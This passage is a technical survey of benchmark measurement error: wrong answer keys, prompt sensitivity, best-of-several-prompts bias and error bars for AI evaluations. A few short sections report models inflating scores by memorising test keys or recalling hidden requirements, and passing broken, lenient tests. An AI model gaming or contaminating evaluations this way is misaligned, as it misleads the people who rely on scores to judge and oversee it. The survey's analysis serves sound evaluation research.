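A perfect model scores 1 − e, which is the benchmark's ceiling. With e = 6%, a true rise from 90% to 98% appears as 84.6% to 92.1%. The gain shrinks only slightly, from 8 percentage points to 7.5. But the observed error rate only roughly halves, from 15.4% to 7.9%, while the true error rate falls by a factor of five, from 10% to 2%.

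This matters for trends because scores follow an S-shaped curve that flattens as they approach 100%. Analysts often straighten the curve by converting each score p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), before fitting a line. On this scale, the true rise is 1.69 but the observed rise is 0.76. The next table shows four models, each with a true capability 1.69 higher than the last.

| Model | True score | Observed score | True logit | Observed logit | Observed gain |
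|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62.3% | 58.6% | 0.50 | 0.35 | |
| Second | 90.0% | 84.6% | 2.20 | 1.70 | 1.36 |
| Third | 98.0% | 92.1% | 3.89 | 2.46 | 0.76 |
| Fourth | 99.6% | 93.6% | 5.59 | 2.69 | 0.23 |

Progress is steady, but it appears nearly to stop if the observed scores are treated as exact. At a true score T, the observed slope on the logit scale is the true slope multiplied by (1 − T) / (1 − (1 − e)T), where e is the wrong-key rate. With e at 6%, the multiplier is 0.94 at a true score of 50% and 0.25 at 98%. It falls to one half when the model's error rate is about equal to e. Wrong keys at this rate therefore distort the trend only slightly while models score 50%, but severely once they score above 90%.

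Neither repeated runs nor a larger benchmark made in the same way reduces the effect of label errors. With 1,000 items, the 84.6% score has a sampling error of 1.1 points, but label errors lower the score by 5.4 points.

Averaging over many models doesn't remove the problem, because they are all graded against the same key. An analyst who treats label errors as independent noise in each score will get wider error bars, but the fitted curve will still bend in the wrong place. Several benchmarks can also share the same errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K and in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had passed unchanged into later benchmarks built from them.

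The formula shrinks every score by the same factor, so the order of the models stays the same. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and found that correcting the labels left their ranking on the full test largely unchanged. However, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database-query benchmarks in which corrections changed the rankings.

Gema and colleagues also report large changes in rank, but some depend on very few items. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to joint first among ten leading models when only the 43 sound items were counted. The top seven models were within one answer of each other.

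### Models that reproduce the wrong answer

The simple formula fails when a model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If it does so on a share m of the items with wrong keys, its score becomes:

observed score = (1 − e) × true score + e × m

With e = 6%, a model that has a true score of 90% and has memorised every wrong key gets 90.6%. A better model with a true score of 95% and no memorised keys gets 89.3%, so the benchmark ranks the weaker model higher.

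A model can learn label mistakes during training, because the training labels often contain the same ones. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on only the ImageNet images where reviewers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Some reversal is unavoidable, because a prediction that matches the wrong label cannot also match the right one. Still, NASNet's first place under the original labels shows that it had learned the dataset's mistakes better than the other models had.

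Language models may have been trained on the test itself. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty items in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, which may be a sign that they had memorised the answer keys. OpenAI has more direct evidence from SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter named edit_only that its description did not ask for, and the model recalled it from the software's later history in its written reasoning. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months.

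Land and Bikel found an extreme case among reward models, which rate other models' answers. On items their method had identified as mislabelled, Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have been trained on the same items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but the responses alone are not enough to tell which.

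Faulty tests can also be too lenient. The best model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the audit found only 482 to 531 sound tasks. At least 56 of the model's passes must have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers' count is right. Tests that accept incomplete work could account for 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. On the rest, the model presumably guessed or remembered requirements missing from the description. One minus the audited error rate is therefore the maximum score only for a model that passes no broken tasks.

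### Relabelling, dropping or modelling

Relabelling keeps every item but requires knowing the right answer, and HLE-Verified left more than a quarter of its items unresolved. Dropping items is easier. Vendrow and colleagues dropped 26 of the 27 faulty GSM8K problems because the questions made no sense, and relabelled the other one. On most of their cleaned benchmarks, no leading model scored 100%, so the errors had been hiding real failures on tests thought to be saturated.

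Dropping faulty items also has drawbacks. Removing the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty would leave 418 in SWE-bench Verified and raise its sampling error by about 9%. If difficult items are more often faulty, the remaining test is also easier. If the auditors check only one model's failures, they remove items it failed unfairly but keep those it passed by matching wrong keys, so its corrected score is too high.

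The third remedy is to leave the items alone and include the errors in the statistical model. Land and Bikel do this for each item, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's latent capability, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c allows for guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an extremely capable model gives the key's answer, which should be near 1 for a sound item and much lower for one with a wrong key.

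Land and Bikel fitted this formula to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Direct estimates of d were unreliable because the fitting procedure could stop at a poor solution, so they fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared how well the two versions explained the answers. Of the 200 items where d = 0 improved the fit most, GPT-5.4 judged 95% to be mislabelled. It combined the assessments of several strong models, so this check would miss errors that all these models make.

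When fitting a trend, it is simpler to use one ceiling per benchmark, so that the expected score is (1 − e) times an S-shaped function of capability. Estimates of the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, can include a similar ceiling on reliability. But scores alone often cannot determine e. For example, observed scores of 84.6% and 92.1% fit steady progress under a 94% ceiling and a slowdown under a 100% ceiling equally well.

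An audit can supply the missing information as a prior. If auditors check 200 random items and find 12 with wrong keys, a uniform prior gives the wrong-key rate e a posterior mean of 6.4% and a 95% credible interval from about 3.5% to 10%. This still leaves a lot of uncertainty near the ceiling, where an observed 92.1% implies a true score of 96.0% if e is 4% and 99.1% if e is 7%. On the logit scale these differ by about 1.5, almost as much as the whole rise from 90% to 98%. A trend fitted with this posterior as its prior for e would therefore give such high scores little weight. If the audit counts ambiguous items as errors, the prior should be lower than the audit rate, because a good model will match the key on some of those items.

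Relabelling can make new scores incomparable with old ones. If one model was scored on the original test and its successor on the corrected one, part of the difference between their scores comes from the corrections. This is a problem when old results are only available as totals. If evaluators kept the answers to each item, they can re-mark them or leave out the dropped items without rerunning any model.

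Epoch AI made both kinds of repair to FrontierMath's hardest problems in January 2026, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In one problem only the marking program was at fault, so Epoch AI marked the stored answers again, and five model versions each gained one correct answer. In another the question itself was wrong, which made the old answers useless. Epoch AI reran that problem only on models that had scored above 10%, so weaker models could not gain from the correction. Each of the 48 private problems is worth about 2 percentage points. A model that is no longer available cannot be rerun on a corrected question, and the analyst then has to treat the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, linked by the models that took both. Keeping the wrong keys would avoid this break in the series but leave the false slowdown in the data.

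## Sensitivity to prompt wording and answer format (from 2023)

A model can lose points because of how the evaluator words the prompt or reads the reply, even when the answer key is right. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a score when the wording or format of the instructions changes but the task does not. Three large experiments in 2023 and 2024 found changes so large that scores from a single prompt seemed hard to trust. Later work traced much of the effect to how the replies were graded.

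### The early experiments

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a heading, and whether options were labelled (A) or [A]. They tested models including Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. In ten draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average 3.1 standard deviations apart, so the median gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points across layouts.

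Prompt layout also affected which model scored higher. If either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different layout.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded task instructions in *State of What Art?*. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 paraphrases, people checked them, and 20 models answered items from 39 tasks. They measured how closely the model rankings agreed across wordings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word puzzles and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

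Some of the most striking examples come from tests with few items. In one puzzle, the model has to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46. The published accuracies are consistent with a test of 26 items, one for each letter, so a single answer would be worth almost 4 points. Even so, the 46-point change is far too large to be due to chance.

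Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested how MMLU rankings depend on the format of multiple-choice questions. They ranked 11 open models, then changed the order of the options, the symbols that label them, or the scoring method. Some models moved by up to eight places. Many models favoured answers in certain positions. Llama 2 7B scored 42% on the original test, 66% when the right answer was always option A, and 23% when it was always option D.

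One of the experiments shuffled the answer options in only three subjects, about 300 items. The standard error of a score on that many items is nearly 3 points, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank. Most of the other experiments used all 14,042 items and have very little sampling error. Small edits to the wording, such as replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", hardly changed the ranking.

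### Were the models or the graders at fault?

All three experiments relied on fairly rigid automatic grading. Mizrahi and colleagues mostly required the model's output to match the expected text exactly. Sclar and colleagues and Alzahrani and colleagues mainly used likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The model doesn't write an answer. If it would naturally have started with "The correct answer is", the letters may all have tiny probabilities, and their order may be a poor indicator of what the model would have answered.

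In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that rigid grading methods had greatly exaggerated prompt sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and graded the answers both with these methods and with a language model as judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and checked whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

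The rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means both templates rank the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Models | Rigid grading | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | All 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

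On the mathematics benchmark MATH, an AI judge added almost nothing because the automatic grader already recognised equivalent expressions, so careful conventional grading can be enough.

Messing gives an example of how much one detail of the answer format can matter. Four wordings of the MMLU prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated accuracy. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the longer replies. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the required answer format. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%, and an evaluator would have concluded that the models were extremely sensitive to wording.

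A model's answers to individual questions can still change with the prompt. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 2 was right under every template or wrong under every template on only 52% of the questions. Its total score can still be stable because gains on some questions often offset losses on others. These changes behave much like run-to-run variance and average out over a long test.

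People also disagree about what should count as an error. If a program has to read the model's output, a right answer in the wrong format is a real failure, and a lenient judge would hide it. If the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge of science, the same failure is noise. Judges can also make errors, although Hua and colleagues got similar results with a second judge, and human graders largely agreed with the first.

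### Newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found considerable sensitivity even in recent models. They altered the items of popular benchmarks by adding typos, padding the prompt with spaces or quotation marks, adding context, or paraphrasing. The table shows how far accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

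| Model | Typing errors and similar | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Much of this differs from what Hua and colleagues measured. Typing errors matter to users, but an evaluator choosing between reasonable prompts would not add them. The paraphrase column is the closest to ordinary variation between evaluators, and scores there fall by less than 1 point for every model except GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which most evaluators would not use to test its full ability.

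Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and one swap between two models with close scores counts as a new order, so the 63% figure does not measure how large the changes were. They attribute about half of the variance in right and wrong answers to the prompt for most open models, and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They describe these shares as upper bounds because they ran each condition only once and could not separate prompt effects from run-to-run variance.

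Researchers disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls steadily with size within a model family, and also falls when the prompt includes one worked example. Romanou and colleagues conclude that scale does not solve the problem. In their results, average sensitivity fell from 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 5.7 for the 70B version, but Qwen 3 8B was more sensitive than Qwen 3 4B.

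Other work from 2026 mostly finds small or moderate effects on total scores. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in two equivalent wordings, and each model's accuracy was similar on both. The share of problems that GPT-5.1 solved in both wordings was clearly lower than its accuracy on a single wording, but for the newer GPT-5.5 it was only 0.76% lower. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and the open model GPT-OSS 20B by about 4 to 5 points. Epoch AI thinks the prompt typically has little effect on how modern reasoning models score on simple benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond.

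For recent models on questions with clear answers, reasonable changes in wording usually move the total score by a few points at most, provided the grader can parse the replies.

### The fixed, average and best prompt

How much of this variation counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. There are three common targets:

- **Fixed-prompt score:** how well the model does with one particular prompt. Other prompts are irrelevant, so prompt sensitivity adds no error.
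- **Average-prompt score:** the mean over a set of plausible prompts. A score from only one of them includes a prompt error.
- **Best-prompt score:** how well the model does with the prompt that suits it best. This is useful to a company that will tune one prompt for its product.

A model's score with its best prompt can be much higher than its average score across prompts. On a rhyming task, Mizrahi and colleagues found that Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for the highest best-prompt score, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across prompts.

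Estimating the average-prompt score need not take more answers than estimating the fixed-prompt score. On the invented benchmark of 200 items, a single run has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the choice of prompt adds a standard deviation of 2 points, ten runs with one randomly chosen prompt estimate the average-prompt score on those items with a standard error of 2.2 points. One run with each of ten prompts uses the same number of answers and has a standard error of 1.1 points. Repeating the same prompt is better only when the evaluator cares about that prompt in particular.

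### Estimating scores over a hundred prompts

An evaluator may want the distribution of scores across prompts, for instance to see how a model performs with an unusually bad prompt. Running 100 prompts on every item would require 100 times as many model responses as an ordinary evaluation. PromptEval, which Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates the distribution from a small fraction of those responses.

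The method samples pairs of prompts and items so that each prompt, and each item, appears about equally often. It then fits an item response model, a simpler version of the formula that Land and Bikel used to find label errors. PromptEval analyses one language model at a time, so prompts take the place that models had there:

P(correct answer to item j with prompt i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ measures how well prompt i works, and βⱼ measures how hard item j is. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. To estimate a prompt's score, PromptEval keeps the answers it has observed and fills in the missing ones with the model's predicted probabilities. The 100 estimated scores form a distribution, from which the evaluator can read the median or the 5th and 95th percentiles.

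Averaging the observed answers for each prompt would work badly. With 1,600 answers spread over 100 prompts, each prompt has 16 answers, so at an accuracy of 60% its average has a standard error of 12 points. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the raw averages would be spread about six times as widely as the true scores. PromptEval corrects for whether a prompt happened to get easy or difficult items. It can also make θᵢ depend on features of the prompt, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning, so that answers to one prompt help estimate the scores of similar prompts.

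On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates using only as many model answers as two ordinary evaluations, or 2% of the number needed to run every template in full. Estimating the extremes of the distribution took more answers than estimating the median. They also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Scores averaged over all subjects varied relatively little between templates, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was typically around 10 points.

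That contrast arises because a template that worked well for one subject was often no better than the others for another. The basic formula has no term for such interactions, since it assumes that a prompt that helps on one item helps on all of them. Polo and colleagues analysed each subject separately, which reduces the problem. The estimated distribution also depends on which prompts the evaluator supplies, including any that nobody would use.

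### Why the best of several prompts looks too good

Reporting the best score from several prompts raises the expected score even if all the prompts are equally good. Suppose that the model in the running example has a true score of 60% on the 200 items with every prompt. The evaluator tries k prompts, runs each one once and reports the highest score. The differences between the scores are then nothing but run-to-run variance, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The expected best score is:

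expected best = 60% + cₖ × 2.7 points

The factor cₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Prompts tried | cₖ | Expected best score | Expected score when the winner is rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 63.2% | 60% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 64.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 65.1% | 60% |

A team that tries ten prompts would therefore score about 4 points higher than a team that tries one, even if both use the same model. On a benchmark of 2,000 similar items, the advantage would be about 1.3 points.

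In practice some prompts really are better, so part of the best prompt's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the other part:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × s × cₖ

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. If real differences between prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, s is 3.4 points and h² is 0.35. The best of ten prompts then scores 5.2 points above the average on the first run, of which 1.8 points are a real advantage and 3.4 points are noise.

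The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this, as does *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Rerunning the chosen prompt on the original items corrects for a lucky first run, but the prompt may still suit those items unusually well.

The choice of prompts can also change which model ranks first. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. Choosing prompts to favour one model could put any of the six first, including models that came last with the standard prompts. Developers can do something similar by submitting many versions of a model. Messing cites a finding that 27 private versions of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena, a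 leaderboard based on human votes, and only the best result was published. If all 27 were equally good, the best score would, on average, exceed their true score by about two standard deviations of the noise.

This bias can also create a false trend. If developers in the running example tried two prompts per model at first and 20 later, reported scores would rise by 3.6 points even if the models did not improve. Fitting a trend line only to record-holding models causes a similar bias.

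### Effects on rankings and trends

A prompt can change the scores of all models by the same amount, or it can help some more than others. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, separates these two effects, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains for ratings by language models. For benchmark scores, the separation looks like this:

score of model m with prompt p = average score of m + common effect of p + specific effect of p on m + remaining error

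When two models answer the same prompt, the common effect cancels out of the difference between their scores. Only the effects specific to each model and the remaining error can change their order.

*AlienBench* (2026) tests how original the alien creatures invented by language models are. Its results appear to show both effects. The table shows the scores of four models under the original prompt and two rewordings.

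| Model | Original prompt | Wording A | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 6.57 | 4.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 4.10 | 5.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 3.43 | 2.27 |

Wording A raised every model's score, by 1.7 on average, and left the order unchanged. Wording C mainly raised the scores of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from first place to third. Each score is based on only ten responses per wording, so part of the pattern may be chance. Open-ended tasks like this one may also be more sensitive to wording than questions with one right answer.

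Most of the evidence suggests that the effect of prompt layout varies from model to model. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the layouts that suited different models, and Polo and colleagues found no templates that models generally preferred. Giving every model the same prompt therefore doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because that prompt may suit one model better than the others. Averaging over several prompts reduces this error.

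A common effect doesn't change the slope of a trend as long as the prompt stays the same, because it shifts every point equally. Changing the standard prompt produces a jump, just as switching to a better scaffold does. If true progress is 5 points a year and a new prompt adds 3 points to every model's score, that year's gain looks like 8 points. Specific effects normally add scatter around the trend, but they can distort it if new prompts are designed around the newest models.

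Standard prompts change along with the models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's evaluation library adds the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, but not for reasoning models. Combining scores from different sources can also mix evaluation settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings, which are often unreported. An evaluator can estimate the effect of a prompt change by running several models with both the old prompt and the new one.

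Even with a fixed prompt, differences in answer format can distort the trend. Suppose an older model can answer 60% of the items, but a strict grader rejects a tenth of its correct answers because of their format, so it scores 54%. A newer model can answer 70% and always uses the right format. The measured gain is 16 points, of which 6 come from better formatting. Regrading the stored answers with a more flexible grader would remove those 6 points.

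## Error bars for a limited number of questions (from 2024)

Even with a perfect answer key and a fixed prompt, a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included. For years AI developers printed the highest score in bold and rarely gave an error bar. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explained how to calculate one with methods already used for experiments in other sciences. Anthropic, the AI company where Miller works, asks in *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) whether a model that outscores another is more capable or the choice of questions happened to favor it.

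### Items as draws from a larger pool

Miller treats a benchmark's items as random draws from an imaginary, infinitely large pool of similar items, which statisticians call a super-population. A model's score on item i then has two parts:

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get on that item over endless attempts, and εᵢ is the luck of one attempt. The evaluator wants to know the model's average over the whole pool. The best estimate is s̄, the mean of the n observed scores, and its standard error is:

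SE = √[sum of (sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

If every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄) / n), where s̄ is the mean score and n is the number of items. The formula includes variation from which items were sampled and from randomness in each attempt, because both add to the spread of the observed scores. A score of 65% has a standard error of 0.7 points on the 5,000 items of the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 3.7 points on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval. Miller recommends reporting the number of items and the standard error with every score.

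Using the shortcut for right-or-wrong answers on items that can earn partial credit makes the confidence intervals too wide. Miller notes that Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, one of the first to include confidence intervals, made this mistake.

### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes that the items are independent draws, but many benchmarks draw them in groups. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists use:

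SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different items i and j in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If scores within a group tend to be above or below the average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If a model gets either all of a group right or all of it wrong, each group counts as one item.

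Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each given in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points |

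The correction can change whether a difference is significant. In an example Miller invented, two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. With the ordinary formula, the difference of 2.7 points has a standard error of 1.2 and looks significant. Accounting for the groups raises the standard error to 1.7, and the 95% interval then runs from the first model being 6.1 points behind the second to being 0.7 points ahead.

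Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem. A small mathematics model answered every problem 64 times, and each evaluation used 16 of those answers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. It rose to 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so it contained the true score in 99% of the draws with 100 templates but only 51% of those with ten.

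A formula from survey research explains the difference. If each group has m items and scores within a group have correlation ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, so ten variants per template multiply the variance by about 7.7. The 100 problems therefore give about as precise an estimate as 13 independent ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, scores on tasks from the same project have a correlation of only about 0.04. Even this small correlation matters because the 500 tasks come from just 12 projects. If each project supplied the same number of tasks, the standard error for generalizing to other projects would be about 1.6 times the ordinary one, which treats tasks as independent.

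Corrections of this kind need many groups. Qiu drew 40 tasks from two projects and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole projects, which is similar to Miller's method. The intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Widening the ordinary interval instead, using a ρ estimated from other models' results, raised this to about 95%.

### Several answers per item

Miller also recommends averaging several answers per item, which reduces only the within-item variance. Suppose a model's success probabilities across items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is then 1/12 and the within-item variance of a single answer is 1/6. Averaging two answers per item reduces the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many answers are averaged.

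For multiple-choice questions that a model answers immediately, an evaluator can eliminate the within-item variance by using the probability the model gives the correct option as the score. This does not work for models that reason at length before answering.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. If the items in the example are true-or-false questions, then at temperature 0 the model always answers an item correctly if its success probability at the original temperature was above one half, and always incorrectly if it was below. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it. The expected score can also change. If the success probabilities were spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it would rise from 67% to 75%.

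### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models answered different items, the variance of the difference between their scores would be the sum of the two variances. When they answer the same items, part of the luck affects both. An easy set of items raises both scores and leaves the difference much as it was. With ρ now standing for the correlation between the models' item scores, the standard error of the difference is:

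SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

The easiest way to calculate it is to subtract one model's score from the other's on every item and treat the differences as a single set of scores. Suppose two models each answer 500 items once, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 290 | 60 |
| A wrong | 35 | 115 |

Model A scores 70% and model B 65% on the same 500 questions. A's score minus B's is 1 on 60 questions, −1 on 35 and 0 on the other 405, so the mean difference is 0.05. The variance of the difference is 95/500 − 0.05² = 0.1875, and the standard error of the mean is √(0.1875/500), or 1.9 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is 1.2 to 8.8 points. An analyst who knew only the two totals would get a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval from −0.8 to 10.8, which includes zero. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,170 questions per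 model to match the precision of the paired one.

The correlation between the two models' answers in this example is 0.57. The next table shows how the interval would change if the scores stayed at 70% and 65% but the models agreed on more or fewer items.

| Correlation | Items on which they differ | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | −0.8 to 10.8 points |
| 0.3 | 154 | 0.1 to 9.9 points |
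| 0.6 | 89 | 1.3 to 8.7 points |
| 0.8 | 45 | 2.4 to 7.6 points |

Paired comparison needs no extra evaluation runs, but it requires each model's result on every item, and many developers publish only totals. Miller therefore asks developers to report paired differences and correlations alongside the scores. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a multi-level statistical model that includes Miller's paired and clustered formulas as special cases.

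### Two ways to misread error bars

One model's lead over another can be statistically significant even when their error bars overlap, though readers often assume that overlap means a tie. In the 500-item example, A's lead is significant even though its 95% interval (66% to 74%) overlaps model B's (61% to 69%) by about 3 points. If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors. The gap is significant at 2.8 standard errors if the models were tested on separate items, and at 2.0 if they were tested on the same items and their item scores have a correlation of 0.5.

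The opposite mistake is common with bars that extend one standard error each way. Such a bar contains the true score only about 68% of the time. Two of them stop overlapping at a gap of 2 standard errors, and equally good models tested on separate items would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time by chance. Charts often omit which kind of bar they show. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends 95% intervals as the default for this reason, and suggests fading the bars out gradually toward the 99.9% limits so that readers don't treat the ends as sharp boundaries. Neither kind of bar accounts for the correlation between the models' scores, so for a close comparison the developer has to publish an interval for the difference.

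### How many items are enough?

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Miller adapts the standard formula for the number of items:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

δ is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, and ω² is the between-item variance of the true difference between the models. σ_A² and σ_B² are their within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85.

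In the 500-item example, each model answered once and the bracket equals 0.1875. Detecting a true lead of 3 points would take 7.85 × 0.1875 / 0.03², or about 1,640 items. A lead of 1 point would take nine times as many, about 14,700. With 500 items, the smallest lead the test would detect 80% of the time is 5.4 points. If A's true lead is 5 points, the measured difference would not be statistically significant in more than a quarter of repetitions with fresh items.

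Miller calculates in an example that detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 items, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Miller makes a small error in taking ω² to be 1/9. The example assumes evenly spread success probabilities, a correlation of 0.5 and no within-item variance, which make ω² 1/12 and reduce the requirement to 727 items. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third. The advice is still reasonable, because most evaluations do have within-item variance.

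For a benchmark with 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, Miller calculates that sampling ten answers per item instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Leading models often differ by less than that. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the Machine Learning Society applied Miller's method to accuracy benchmarks and found that many published gaps were smaller than the tests could detect.

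### When the normal approximation fails

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Benchmarks have been getting harder and more expensive to write, and some have only a few dozen questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the approximation is too inaccurate for benchmarks this small.

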